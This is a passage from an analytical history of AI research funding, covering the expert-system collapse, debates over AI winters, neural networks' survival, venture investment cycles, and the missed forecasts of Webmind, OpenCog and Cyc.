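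Some software companies moved their products to cheaper hardware, which should have helped them, but their customers had trouble keeping the systems up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $5.9 million a year, which DEC could easily afford with savings of $40 million. A company that saved $4 million and needed 30 such people would have had only $1 million left before paying for software and computers. A shortage of AI specialists pushed wages up further.

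Phillips also blames the companies' management. Many founders came from universities and had little business experience. They confused selling a product with selling consulting, and sold general tools to customers who lacked the skill to use them. Much of their software did not work with the customers' existing computers. Relational databases also came out of research laboratories at about this time, but companies such as Oracle turned them into products that businesses everywhere could use.

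The collapse therefore happened mostly because customers lost confidence, though investors and government managers did too. Cuts to the US federal budget contributed, and DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. But total federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988, so a shortage of public money cannot explain why the companies were already in trouble.

Much of the technology survived. Companies rebranded rule-based software as "business logic" in the 1990s and used similar methods in network security. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. Phillips took the title of her thesis from a complaint in the industry that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked.

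### Were there two AI winters?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter (usually dated from about 1974 to 1980, with a second from about 1987 to 1993) was not a general collapse. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, it had 3,500. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

Membership measures interest, and joining a society costs far less than employing a researcher. Some of the new members may have been students or programmers who never did any AI research. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with a dying field. Nearly 1,000 people also registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and at least seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977.

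| Measure | 1970s | Late 1980s and 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Cuts in Britain; DARPA's money for its main US laboratories hardly fell | US spending rose to $274 million in 1988; one DARPA research budget that included AI fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996 |
| Participation | SIGART membership almost tripled between 1973 and 1978 | Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999 |
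| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English texts | Rose steadily | Fell, and by 2010 were less than a third as common as at their peak |
| Companies | Few depended on AI | Many start-ups failed |

Counts of doctoral dissertations are less useful for dating an AI winter. The National Research Council counted dissertations in AI and related fields from 1956 to 1995, but each year's total reflects admissions several years earlier. Computer science was also growing quickly, with American universities awarding 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. The number of AI students could therefore rise even while AI's share of computer science students fell.

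Haigh suggests that the story of a first AI winter came from the famous laboratories, whose researchers felt DARPA's new demands most strongly and were also the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches. The evidence supports his view that the field as a whole did not collapse, at least in the United States. But machine translation suffered severe losses after 1966, as did British AI after 1973.

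The second AI winter lasted longer than the usual dates suggest, and conference attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh says grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs. However, he found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

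Even then, the contraction was uneven. AI funding and publications rose in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the United States, annual patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, although changes in patent rules probably explain part of the increase.

### How IBM kept statistical speech research alive

IBM was also funding speech recognition research when DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976. The company was facing competition from smaller computers and hoped that speech recognition would give customers a reason to buy its powerful mainframes. This commercial purpose did not depend on DARPA's opinion of AI, and IBM did not even describe the work as AI.

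Fred Jelinek's group at IBM counted words in large collections of text to estimate which were likely to follow one another. Such collections were scarce before the web, and the group's best source was legal documents from the antitrust case against IBM, which the company had already transcribed into about 100 million machine-readable words. By 1984 the group's system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe took all night to process a sentence.

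In the late 1980s IBM applied the same statistical approach to translation, with impressive results. ALPAC had been right about the systems it tested, but its scientific advisers expected progress to come from a deeper understanding of language. Victor Yngve of MIT, for example, thought machines would have to understand a text before they could translate it adequately. IBM instead used much less linguistic theory and far more data. A committee in 1966 could not easily have tested that approach, because it would have lacked the necessary computers and text.

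Companies can also stop funding research for their own reasons. IBM could afford its research on statistical methods because its main business was profitable, but another company might have ended the work after several years without a product. DARPA's renewed funding from 1984 also helped these methods.

### How neural networks survived

Neural networks had fallen out of favour well before the second winter. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers removed that limit, but researchers needed a practical way to adjust the weights in every layer. By the early 1980s the main AI textbooks either ignored neural networks or dismissed them.

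The research continued in psychology, engineering and physics departments, often under the name of pattern recognition or machine learning. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how a method called back-propagation could train networks with several layers. The program compares a network's answer with the correct one, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

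Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now called CIFAR, made him a fellow and gave him more time for research. In 2004 it funded Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a new programme he led. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. The money helped scattered researchers meet regularly and exchange results.

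Journalists report that the programme cost a few hundred thousand Canadian dollars a year. At C$400,000 a year, the total would have reached about C$3.2 million by 2012. That year, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. A few months later, Google bought the three men's new company for about $44 million.

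Deep learning depended on more than the C$3.2 million. Universities paid the researchers' salaries, and other agencies gave them grants. Bell Laboratories had supported LeCun's work on handwritten digits, which used training data from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using his methods to read cheques. AlexNet also needed a huge set of labelled photographs, which another group had assembled, and fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was making progress independently.

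CIFAR helped by supporting neural network researchers while their idea was out of fashion and those other resources were still becoming available. Neural networks would probably have returned without CIFAR, but perhaps later or in another country. Their success also makes patient funding look safer than it was. Funders supported other alternatives in the 1990s, including artificial life, which tried to reproduce evolution and other biological processes in software. It never became the broad new science its supporters wanted.

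### What start-ups financed in booms show

If unfashionable ideas depend on patient backers when funding is scarce, investors might waste money on poor ideas when it is plentiful. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf tested this in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013). They studied more than 12,000 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, and called a market "hot" when investors were financing many new companies at once.

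Start-ups first financed in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading and produced more patents, which later inventors cited more often. This pattern suggests that investors took larger risks in hot markets, since merely accepting worse companies would explain the additional failures but not the more valuable successes. The pattern held even for the most experienced investors.

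One explanation is that a start-up usually raises money in several rounds, so its first investor has to consider whether others will fund the next one. Suppose a conventional company has a 30% chance of becoming worth $50 million, and an unusual one has a 5% chance of becoming worth $500 million. Their expected values are $15 million and $25 million, so at the same price the unusual company is the better investment. If funding becomes scarce and the unusual company has only a 50% chance of finding its next investor, however good its early results, its expected value falls to $12.5 million. The conventional company is then the better investment if it can survive on early sales, even though neither technology has changed.

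Good ideas might also attract money and cause the boom. To allow for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used changes in the money flowing into buyout funds, which invest in mature companies. These flows tend to rise and fall with venture capital but should have little to do with the quality of new start-ups. The results suggested that plentiful money itself led investors to choose more unusual companies. This conclusion depends on the assumption about buyout funds, and a high valuation does not prove that a company has made a scientific advance.

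Booms may therefore be the best time to start an unusual project, but a project started during a boom may need its second round of funding after the boom has ended. Webmind, for example, ran out of money after the dot-com crash. A backer can reduce this risk by reserving money for a second round, or by giving the project enough money at the start to reach a result that a sceptical investor could check. A backer should also expect most such projects to fail. If each project has the 5% chance of success used in the example, even a backer of twenty independent projects would have a 36% chance of seeing none succeed.

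## Webmind and OpenCog: projects said to lack only money

Webmind raised its money in the boom of the late 1990s and closed in the crash that followed. Its founder, Ben Goertzel, has since kept trying to build AGI from related designs, and has often named lack of money as a main obstacle. He also wrote frankly about Webmind's software in the weeks around its closure, so readers can compare his forecasts with what the company had built.

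### Three years of short runways

Goertzel had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science. He believed that a program able to read and understand much of the internet could help turn it into a "global brain". Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, found his writing online in late 1996. Rogers reports that the two formed a company early the next year. The company, Intelligenesis, later took the name of its software, Webmind.

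The founders struggled to interest venture capitalists, so Pazer's family put up the first money in early 1998. Goertzel (2001) recalls in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that it was enough to support the six founders for about three months. Then Tom Petzinger wrote about them in the Wall Street Journal, and wealthy readers sent enough money for another half-year or so. When that was nearly gone, the friend who had introduced Goertzel to Petzinger made the company a large loan, which lasted until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before wages were due.

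Few of these backers could judge the technology. Goertzel thought a handful of the individual investors understood it, while most saw clever people doing something exciting during a boom. One partner at the Chicago firm pitched Webmind to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because investors would either become very rich or have a good story to tell.

In early 1999 the venture capitalists wanted to invest more than the founders thought necessary, to give the company a larger reserve. The founders tried to persuade them to invest less, because they expected revenue soon and thought raising more later would be easy.

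Intelligenesis (1999) announced in April that Andy Siciliano would become chief executive. Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, invested heavily himself and later raised more from his friends and associates. The staff grew to 130, including 60 in Brazil. Goertzel does not say how much the company raised in total. If each employee cost an average of $60,000 a year, which allows for lower pay in Brazil, the full staff would have cost $7.8 million a year.

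In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest in Webmind. It withdrew after eight months of negotiation, when Webmind was already arranging the bank transfer. Part of a replacement funding round then fell through because of a minor scandal involving one of the investors. By this time many of the dot-com companies that had shown interest in Webmind's products were laying off their own staff, and Webmind's debts put off new investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

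In a statement, Webmind described the lost investment only as a multimillion-dollar round. At the assumed rate of spending, $5 million would have paid the full staff for less than eight months. Goertzel accepted that the money would not have secured the company's long-term future. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as makers of new computer chips sometimes do. He thought he could probably have found it in 1998 if he had known more about business.

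### Products to pay the wages

The founders had always planned to sell something while they built the thinking machine. Pazer had seen one group of market analysts study numbers while another studied the news, and she wanted a program that did both. Goertzel had told her that this would be easy compared with building human-level intelligence. The resulting Market Predictor extracted concepts from news reports and combined them with patterns in past prices.

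He reports good test results, but the product was very hard to sell. Potential customers had met too many people who wrongly believed they could predict markets, and even Siciliano's reputation persuaded few of them. By 2001 the Market Predictor was running only a small hedge fund.

Webmind next tried to identify worthwhile messages on financial message boards. The Market Predictor was unsuited to this, because messages that helped predict a share price, such as a hundred insults aimed at Microsoft, might not be worth reading. The company therefore wrote separate software to sort messages, and developed it into a general document classifier. Goertzel claimed that the classifier was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for its competitors, but gave no details of the test. The classifier attracted a few customers, including the American office of a large Swiss bank. Webmind also built a search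 engine and a program that recommended products to online shoppers.

This work took people away from AGI. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, puts the AI development team at roughly 45 people in March 2001, little more than a third of Webmind's peak staff. At the start of that year, even this team had split its work between a text-analysis engine for the company's products and a conversation engine. Only the conversation engine was a direct attempt at general intelligence.

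Webmind's products gave little evidence that its AGI design worked. The company found that it could predict markets and classify text with simpler programs, which borrowed a few parts from the main system and ran much faster. Sales therefore showed that Webmind's engineers could write useful software, but customers were not buying or testing general intelligence.

### How the AI Engine was supposed to think

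Goertzel based the main system, the Webmind AI Engine, on his theory that a mind is a large population of small agents, each with little intelligence of its own. The agents look for patterns in the outside world and in one another, and create new agents to represent what they find.

In the software, a node stood for a thing, an idea or an action, and a link stood for a relationship between nodes. Each link typically had one number for the strength of the relationship and another for the confidence in that estimate. For example, after the system processes many reports about birds, one agent loosely links "bird" and "flying" because they often occur together. A reasoning agent then examines the link and infers that birds fly. The system can keep this general statement and delete most of the reports to save memory. If it also stores the statement that flying objects can fall, it can infer that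 birds can fall, even if no report described one falling.

Other agents created new ideas by combining existing nodes, in a process modelled on biological evolution. Activity also spread from each node to the nodes linked to it, which helped the system allocate its computing time.

Each method was supposed to make up for a weakness in another. A reasoning program, for example, can spend hours reaching correct but irrelevant conclusions, and the loose associations were meant to direct its search. But such a system has a vast number of possible combinations to consider. Ten items can form about a thousand groups, and thirty can form about a billion. James Lighthill had raised a similar objection to AI in 1973. Webmind's designers tried to limit the combinations by deleting less useful nodes and focusing most closely on those in a small short-term memory.

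In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. The AI Engine's environment would be the internet, and its goals would include talking to people in simple English, learning their preferences and predicting economic data. He wanted it to seem intelligent and self-aware to most intelligent people who talked to it, though he did not expect it to pass for a human.

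### What existed in spring 2001

Goertzel called the AI Engine three quarters finished when the company closed. He and his colleagues had also estimated that Webmind had written 85–90% of the necessary code, though they added "in theory". Neither figure measures how much of the system worked.

| Stage | State of the AI Engine |
|---|---|
| Designed | A full set of agents and modules, which the team considered apparently complete |
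| Coded | More than 750,000 lines of Java |
| Running | Version 0.5, with all the modules working together across many machines, but too slow for most products |
| Tested | Some parts, separately and together, on text analysis; not every process in realistic situations or interesting combinations |
| Not yet working | Learning language through interaction with people |

By Goertzel's account, version 0.5 was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also used too much memory. The team planned a three-to-six-month redesign, which they expected to make it several orders of magnitude faster. One engineer had already rewritten the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, a language that usually runs faster than Java.

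The system also had hundreds of adjustable settings, which controlled things like how speculative its reasoning was. If only ten of these mattered and each had five possible values, there would be nearly 10 million combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years. Engineers have better methods, but all of them require repeated tests, and the system was too slow for that. Webmind planned to adjust each module separately and use the results as starting points for the whole system. Its limited experience suggested that this would give acceptable values.

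The company said at its closure that the AI Engine had been scheduled for completion in mid-2002 and would then show "true human-level intelligence". The development team's own schedule was slightly later and much more detailed:

- Autumn 2001: simple conversations in KNOW, a formal language that Webmind had invented.
- February 2002: simple conversations in English.
- Autumn 2002: intelligent conversation, in version 1.0.
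- December 2003: version 2.0, which would prove mathematical theorems and improve its own code.

The schedule allowed only about eight months to get from simple English to intelligent conversation, and the system could not yet do either. Goertzel and colleagues called the dates very rough and said the bankruptcy had made them obsolete.

Goertzel's longer article also contradicts the company's statement about what the finished system could do. He expected the first version to be "significantly stupider than humans overall", and one that could compete with people to follow perhaps a couple of years later. So even if Webmind had kept to its schedule, the system would probably not have reached human-level intelligence by his own standard in 2002.

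### Was the remaining work only engineering?

Goertzel compared his staff to a team that had built the world's first rocket and run out of money before fitting the nosecone. Rocket engineers can measure an engine's thrust on a test stand long before launch, but Webmind had no comparable measure of general intelligence. Goertzel said that no one could even attempt an IQ test for the system until many intelligent programs of the same type existed.

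Some practical tests could still have shown what kind of work remained.

| Test | Result if only engineering remained | Result if research remained |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system much faster | It learns more, and the gain is predictable | It runs faster but learns no better |
| Combine the modules | They do better together than separately | They add little or interfere with one another |
| Set an unfamiliar task | It learns with its existing kinds of agent | Programmers have to add a new kind |
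| Compare successive estimates | The remaining work shrinks as expected | Each trial reveals more work |

Webmind could not carry out the speed test and could combine the modules only to a limited extent. Its work on language resembled the unfamiliar task. The team first tried to have the system learn language from patterns in text, but this did not work well. They turned to databases of grammar compiled by linguists, then decided that the system would also have to learn from experience, as a child does. That required new kinds of agent and a new way of representing actions, so the difficulty was not simply a lack of speed.

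The estimates also kept changing. In 1999 the modules began to work together and the team thought real intelligence was close, but the software could not support the modules and the Brazilian engineers had to rewrite its core. At the end of 2000 Goertzel again thought the engineering was basically done, until version 0.5 proved too slow. On 9 April 2001 he wrote that the company would not have to rebuild the system again. A passage in *Webmind* about work done in the two months after the closure leaves open whether the team would need an entirely new codebase.

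One piece of evidence for Goertzel's view is that during 2000 his team stopped feeling the need for new kinds of agent and began to reduce the number of kinds, as one would expect if the design were nearly finished. But the team had not yet been able to test the whole system properly, so they may not have found out what was missing.

Goertzel also wrote that there was no real way to speed up the AI work, because the team had to run into many dead ends and back out of them. That is a fair description of research, so a larger budget would mainly have given the team more time.

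If Webmind was 300 times too slow and computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, hardware alone would have closed the gap in about twelve years, or about sixteen if the doubling took two years. Goertzel's later projects ran on far better computers and did not reach human-level intelligence either, which suggests that speed was not the only obstacle. This evidence is indirect, because those projects used different software and cannot show how Webmind's would have performed.

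### Novamente and OpenCog

A handful of Webmind's American staff and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the AI Engine without pay. In June 2001, Goertzel used *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) to look for investors in a new company that would apply Webmind's technology to gene and protein data. He was again trying to support his research by selling something more limited.

Goertzel's main successor to Webmind was Novamente, a small company that developed a new AGI design and sold AI services. In 2008 he and his colleagues used some of its software to start OpenCog, an open-source project that kept Webmind's central idea of several learning methods sharing one network of nodes and links. Novamente paid for some of the work, and volunteers contributed. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the effects of advanced AI, had made Goertzel its director of research and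 also paid for part of the project.

In OpenCog's early years, Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that the design could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. Unusually, he named the funding he needed. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was adequate. He added that with great care and not too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results in as little as three years.

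OpenCog's published roadmap listed full human-level AGI as a milestone for 2019 to 2021. A member of its Hong Kong team argued that the project needed no major conceptual breakthrough and was unlikely to take more than twenty years with adequate funding.

In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed developing one AGI design through several applications at once, including video games, robots, genomics and theorem proving. They thought this variety would keep the design from becoming too specialised, and projected that the work could take a decade or less. They also described complex AGI designs of the time as "partially implemented and inadequately tested", which would have been true of Webmind in 2001.

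The roadmap's final year, 2021, passed without OpenCog reaching its milestone.

### SingularityNET's money and Hyperon

In December 2017 Goertzel raised far more money than OpenCog's low-budget plan required. SingularityNET, a company he led, sold $36 million of a digital token called AGI. finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record* reports that the sale took 66 seconds. According to the company's announcement, reproduced by FinSMEs (2017), buyers wanted $361 million worth, but SingularityNET limited how much each could contribute. Goertzel was delighted to have "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions" (*SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*).

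SingularityNET could not spend all of the $36 million on research, because it had also promised buyers an online marketplace where developers and companies could trade AI services, and it had to build, run and promote this. Cryptocurrencies also fell sharply in 2018, which would have reduced the value of any proceeds the company still held in them. The size of the sale therefore does not show how much money reached AGI research. In 2024 SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in computers for that research, but an announcement does not show how much it spent.

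In July 2020, less than three years after the token sale, Goertzel again named lack of funding as a main obstacle. He told Forbes that his company could "fairly likely" reach human-level AGI in five to seven years if it could put reasonable funding into its TrueAGI project. The other main obstacle he named was that existing computers were poorly suited to AGI. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes the interview and adds sceptical commentary.

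TrueAGI was to use Hyperon, a new version of OpenCog. SingularityNET released an early version in 2024, with a programming language called MeTTa in which a program can examine and change its own code. Such a language could help someone build an AGI, but it is not evidence of general intelligence. By late 2026 nobody had publicly shown a Hyperon system with human-level general intelligence. The five years in Goertzel's forecast ended in 2025, and the seven years will end in mid-2027.

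### Were the forecasts conditional?

Goertzel has said that, as far as he can recall, every projection he made about his own work depended on adequate funding. Several clearly did, but he made others without stating this condition.

| When he made it | What he forecast | Funding condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-1997 | A public Webmind prototype in mid-1997 | None in the passage quoted |
| March 2001 | Highly intelligent conversation in 1–3 years | None stated with the estimate |
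| Spring 2001 | A first version of Webmind in 9–24 months | Yes, but no amount |
| OpenCog's early years | Human-level AGI possible in 3–10 years | Yes, with amounts |
| 2014, with Yu | Roadmap possibly complete in a decade or less | None in the paper's summary |
| 2020 | Human-level AGI in 5–7 years | Yes, "reasonable funding" |

The 1997 promise appears in the blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008). Goertzel began coding the first Java version only in April 1997, so he had given himself very little time.

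Any company's schedule assumes that the company will survive, so the bankruptcy is a reasonable excuse for missing the dates in 2002 and 2003. It does not explain why the work took longer than expected in 1999 and 2000, when Webmind employed dozens of people on the AI Engine. Goertzel later described Webmind as well funded for a brief period.

His figures for OpenCog allow a further test of his explanation. The $36 million from the token sale could have covered the low-budget plan of $1.5 million a year for 24 years, or the $10 million plan for more than three and a half. Even an eighth of it, had it reached OpenCog, would have paid for three years of the low-budget plan. The low-budget plan could still have failed without disproving the design, since it depended on avoiding bad luck.

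Either very little of the money went to AGI research, or the research received enough for the low-budget plan and still did not produce the results Goertzel hoped for. Figures for SingularityNET's annual spending on OpenCog and Hyperon, separate from its marketplace, would help show which is true. If Goertzel now thinks his earlier figures were too low, he must also have underestimated the work required.

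### Goertzel's case and the sceptics' reply

Even the token sale raised far less than his rivals have. OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 was about 3,400 times as large, and the final training run for its GPT-4.5 model cost nearly twelve times what the sale raised, on the assumptions used earlier. No company has spent billions of dollars on OpenCog. If one had and got nothing, one could say with some confidence that the approach had failed.

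Neural networks also spent many years out of favour before computers became fast enough to demonstrate their abilities. Goertzel's design may require even more patience, because he expects general intelligence to come from many parts working together, and a few of them running slowly might show little sign of it. Even a sound design could have failed, because Webmind had to look for new money every few months in its early years and its successors started again with fewer people.

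In an online discussion of OpenCog, a sceptic called the promise of AGI within a decade a very extraordinary claim and asked for equally extraordinary evidence. An OpenCog developer replied, half in jest, that people had been making such claims since the field began. Another comment put the chance of success at about 12%, which made the goal ambitious but not that extraordinary. A more general objection was that people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take because they want to appear confident.

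OpenCog's supporters pointed to its detailed design documents, which included mathematical arguments and some experimental results. Goertzel readily admitted that he had no proof the design would produce human-level AGI and no rigorous calculation behind his estimate of three to ten years. He would still have considered the work worthwhile if it took five times as long, and would have had serious doubts only if it took ten times as long. That would be 30 to 100 years, so a backer could wait decades before Goertzel seriously doubted the project.

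The missed forecasts are a good reason to distrust Goertzel's dates but a much weaker reason to doubt his design, since many early supporters of neural networks were also too optimistic. The more serious problem is that neural networks produced useful results on small budgets, from cheque-reading machines to AlexNet, before they attracted large ones. Webmind had roughly 45 people working on its AI Engine, yet neither it nor OpenCog produced a comparable result that depended on the whole design. Goertzel can reply that his system would show its strengths only once the parts worked together, but then a backer could check almost nothing until most of the money was spent.

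His argument that rivals received more money also depends on whether they deserved it. In the 2020 interview he predicted that deep neural networks would stall fairly soon, and said he thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were using up their resources on "intellectual dead ends". This forecast did not depend on his own funding. Neural-network systems have improved greatly since then, though they could still turn out to be a poor route to AGI. An investor who chose OpenCog over them in 2020 because of his forecast would have missed most of the field's progress over the next six years.

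### What Webmind's staff did next

Some of Webmind's people had more lasting success than its software. Pei Wang, its first paid employee, brought his own system for reasoning with limited knowledge and kept developing it after the company closed. Cassio Pennachin joined as a 21-year-old student after answering an online job advertisement, and later ran the Brazilian office. He and Goertzel edited the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*.

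Shane Legg also worked at Webmind before he co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind relied on neural networks and trial-and-error learning, so its achievements are not evidence for Webmind's design. But Webmind gave Legg a job with general intelligence as its stated goal, when very few companies could offer one. Webmind's investors helped pay for that experience, but their shares gave them no stake in DeepMind.

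## Cyc: a project funded for forty years

Cyc never had to close for lack of money. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford to start it in 1984 and led it until he died in August 2023, whereas Webmind lasted about four years. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. He expected that once the computer had enough of this knowledge, it would go on learning by itself.

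### Why Lenat turned to common sense

The Automated Mathematician, the program Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate, searched for interesting mathematical ideas. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and it rediscovered prime numbers before it ran out of promising things to try. His next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped him win a tournament for a space-war game with a fleet so strange that the organisers changed the game's rules. EURISKO too eventually stopped finding useful ideas, according to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, a critical history based on archived web pages, talks and news reports.

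Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem by falling back on a vast store of general knowledge. A doctor with a difficult case, for example, might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that the same lack of knowledge made expert systems fail in unexpected situations. They imagined a medical program with the rule that a patient who reports a symptom has that symptom. The program has no knowledge of conversation or memory, so it can't account for the possibility that a patient might lie, forget or misunderstand the question. A program with general knowledge of these subjects could work out such exceptions.

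### From an assertion to an inference

Cyc stores its knowledge as statements in a logical language. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls this a classic approach whose basic idea would have been familiar to Aristotle and Leibniz. One of the examples in Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, is that you have to be awake to eat. In a simplified form, this becomes:

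If x is eating at time t, then x is awake at time t.

If a user tells the system that Mary is eating at noon, it can infer that Mary is awake at noon, although the user said nothing about sleep.

Longer inferences combine several such rules. Lenat and colleagues considered two sentences, one saying that Napoleon died on St Helena and the other that Wellington was saddened. People react to an event only if they know about it, and they can know about it only if they are alive, so Wellington must have outlived Napoleon. Explaining how he heard the news takes more knowledge, such as that reports about famous people spread widely and reach their old enemies.

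Most everyday rules have exceptions. For example, you can see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc's developers at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up the numbers. They then treated most assertions as true by default and had the program compare arguments for and against a conclusion. They also assigned assertions to contexts, so that vampires could exist in a story without existing in a hospital's records.

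The language had to express complicated statements, such as what one government believes another wants, and this made general reasoning very slow. The developers therefore added specialised reasoning programs, eventually more than 1,100, each fast at a narrow kind of problem. Liu reports that by 2007 they had noticed that Cyc ran faster without its most general reasoner, which they switched off in 2010.

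### The plan of 1985

Lenat's team planned to begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type. They would enter each article's stated facts and the unstated knowledge a reader needed to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add roughly 30,000 more articles, mostly by copying a similar entry and changing the details. For example, they could start the entry for Britannia metal by copying the one for pewter.

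Lenat often compared this work to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to understand ordinary writing. It would then learn by reading and by talking to people, and when it reached the limits of human knowledge it would run its own experiments.

The 1985 paper also described what failure would look like. At the time, each article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and the team expected this to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. If they could not represent one article of each type after a few years of work, they would rethink the entire project. Their test of usefulness was much weaker, because if Cyc did not improve the other AI programs connected to it, they might conclude that it was still too small, and they could repeat that explanation for as long as it was growing.

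Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd started the work knowing they had "little chance of success", but saw no alternative. He gave no percentage, and he was looking back after eleven years, so the remark is weak evidence of what he told his first backers. The team was more hopeful in its 1985 paper, admitting that some of its ideas might fail but expecting to learn valuable lessons anyway.

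### Who paid for Cyc

Cyc began at MCC, an American industrial consortium that funded work on the project's language, editing tools and general knowledge for about ten years. Liu describes this funding as free of academic and commercial pressure.

When MCC wound down, Lenat's group formed a company, Cycorp, in January 1995. It won its first substantial government contract the following year. Later military and intelligence contracts paid for faster ways of entering knowledge, systems that answered analysts' questions, and large databases about terrorism. One of these databases, the Terrorism Knowledge Base, covered more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks. In 2003 Cycorp received $9.8 million from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme that searched data for signs of terrorist plans.

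In 2005 Lenat said that about half of Cycorp's revenue since 1996 had come from government agencies. The rest came from companies, mostly for tools that let users search several databases with a single query. The company was profitable, had no debt and belonged to its employees, so no investor could close it. But it still had to do what its customers wanted, and Lenat estimated that perhaps half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

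Liu believes that Cycorp has been funded entirely by commercial work since 2016. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company that was selling applications of Cyc. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in English, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient.

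Lenat later said that the Cleveland project had needed only 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of Cyc's total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' queries were already in the system. This is the best evidence that one customer's project could reuse knowledge entered for other purposes. However, the figures are Lenat's own, and they do not show whether an ordinary medical database would have served the doctors as well.

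### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat predicted several times, including in 1990 and 2001, that Cyc would soon begin learning for itself. Those two forecasts come from Liu's account of Lenat's publications and interviews.

| Date and source | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, Lenat and colleagues | Finish most of a desk encyclopedia in about ten years, with some 150 person-years of data entry | By 1990 the team was concentrating on what encyclopedias leave out |
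| 1990, Lenat and R.V. Guha | Enough knowledge by 1995 for learning to sustain itself | In 1995 this still lay in the future |
| 1995, Lenat | "Very high" hopes for machine learning and language understanding within ten years | In 2006, about half the sentences that one automatic system took from text were correct |
| 2001, interviews | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |
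| 2016, MIT Technology Review | General knowledge essentially done, with mainly specialist knowledge left to add | In 2023 people still checked each new assertion by hand |

The 1995 statement was a hope, so missing it counts for less than missing the dates of 1990 or 2001. The 2001 forecast also relied on large numbers of internet users adding knowledge, but they never came. Cycorp tried to attract them with an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but Liu found no record of how much knowledge the game collected.

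An earlier target is a clearer test. In 1991 Lenat expected that once Cyc had about 10 million facts, it would learn more easily by reading than from its engineers. By 2015 it had 15 million, and he said the pump was 95% primed. In 2025, when Cyc had about 30 million, Liu found no sign that it was learning independently.

Lenat warned in 1995 that the number of assertions was a poor measure of progress, because one general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and its staff used one rule to state that people in one occupation are unlikely to belong to another unless one is a special case of the other. They therefore didn't have to write a separate assertion for each of roughly a million pairs, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. But Lenat still set targets in numbers of assertions, and his more important forecast was that the system would start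 to learn.

None of the forecasts in the table was conditional on a specific amount of money, and Cycorp stayed in business throughout. Lenat therefore could not blame bankruptcy for the missed dates, whereas Goertzel reasonably could for some of Webmind's.

### How much the work cost

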